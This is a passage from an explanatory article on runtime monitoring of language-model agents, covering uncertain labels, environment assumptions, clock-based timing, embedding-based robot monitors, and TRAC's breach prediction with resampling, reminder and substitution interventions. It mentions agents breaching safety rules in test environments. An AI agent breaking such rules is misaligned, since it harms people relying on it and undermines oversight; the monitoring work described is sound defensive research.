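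A labeller could also mark a doubtful label as unknown. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes a method that represents an unknown input by a symbol and carries it through the calculation. The paper's test cases include heart-rate monitoring. On the ward, if ten labels are high and one is unknown, nobody can tell whether the agent has to call. If it calls in time, it has met any obligation from that window. If it doesn't, the verdict for that window has to stay "undecided", and a person may have to look at the reading.

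Known facts about the environment can settle some of these cases. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) treats an imperfect observation as a set of possible traces and removes those that contradict an assumption. In Trucks, an area can't be free after a package is loaded into it until that package is unloaded. A program that tracked these actions would not need a language model to label the area.

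A label such as "ten minutes have passed" should come from a clock, because language models sometimes get elapsed time wrong. In *Before You Continue* (2026), a test of safety advice in conversations, models asked directly how much time had passed were right in 85% of cases. Existing collections of agent logs often make it impossible to use a clock. The ones that Kekatos and colleagues examined had no timestamps. They also rarely recorded approvals, so a monitor could often check only whether an action was of a risky type.

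*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) monitors robots without separate labels. It evaluates formulas on embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent what its sensors detect. The results agreed closely with the true outcomes in simulated handling tasks, but the method still depends on how well the network represents the scene.

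### Predicting and preventing a breach

TRAC can also run alongside an agent and try to prevent breaches. In this version, it generates several possible continuations, each three steps long, and checks them against the rules. The share that contain a breach is the predicted risk. If the risk reaches a set threshold, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways:

| Intervention | What TRAC does |
|---|---|
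| Resampling | generates five possible outputs and uses the one with the fewest predicted breaches |
| Reminder | puts the residual formula into the prompt in ordinary language |
| Substitution | takes the next action from a copy of the model that has been told the rules but not the task |

In the cooking log, a reminder after step 3 could be "examine the carrot now." Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression to an automaton partly because the automaton's current node would be harder to turn into such an instruction.

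They tested each method in 40 runs per environment, with smaller tasks than in the audit. Trucks, for example, had five packages instead of 20. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the breach rate. The agents' rewards for completing the task stayed similar, so they did not avoid breaches simply by giving up. These results also appear only in charts.

An improvement in a single combination is weak evidence, because even if the three interventions had no effect, at least one of them would look better than no intervention three times out of four by chance. An improvement in every combination is stronger evidence, but a developer would still have to find out which intervention works for a particular agent.

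The predicted risk is also only a rough estimate. The group generated the continuations at a higher temperature than the agent used, which makes the output more varied, so the estimate may overstate the agent's risk of breaking a rule. With few samples, the estimate can also miss a real danger. If 10% of possible continuations contain a breach, none of five samples will contain one 59% of the time.

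Another limitation is that the sampled continuations contain the agent's outputs but no new inputs. This matters little if the agent is about to drop a knife. On the ward, however, the prediction would leave out the next heart-rate readings, which are inputs. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) suggests using a language model to predict events in the environment as well. For example, a model trained on driving logs could predict that a car will probably brake after a pedestrian appears near a crossing. A formal monitor would then check the predicted events against the rule. A wrong prediction could still cause an unnecessary intervention or fail to prevent a breach, but it wouldn't change the monitor's verdict on what actually happened.
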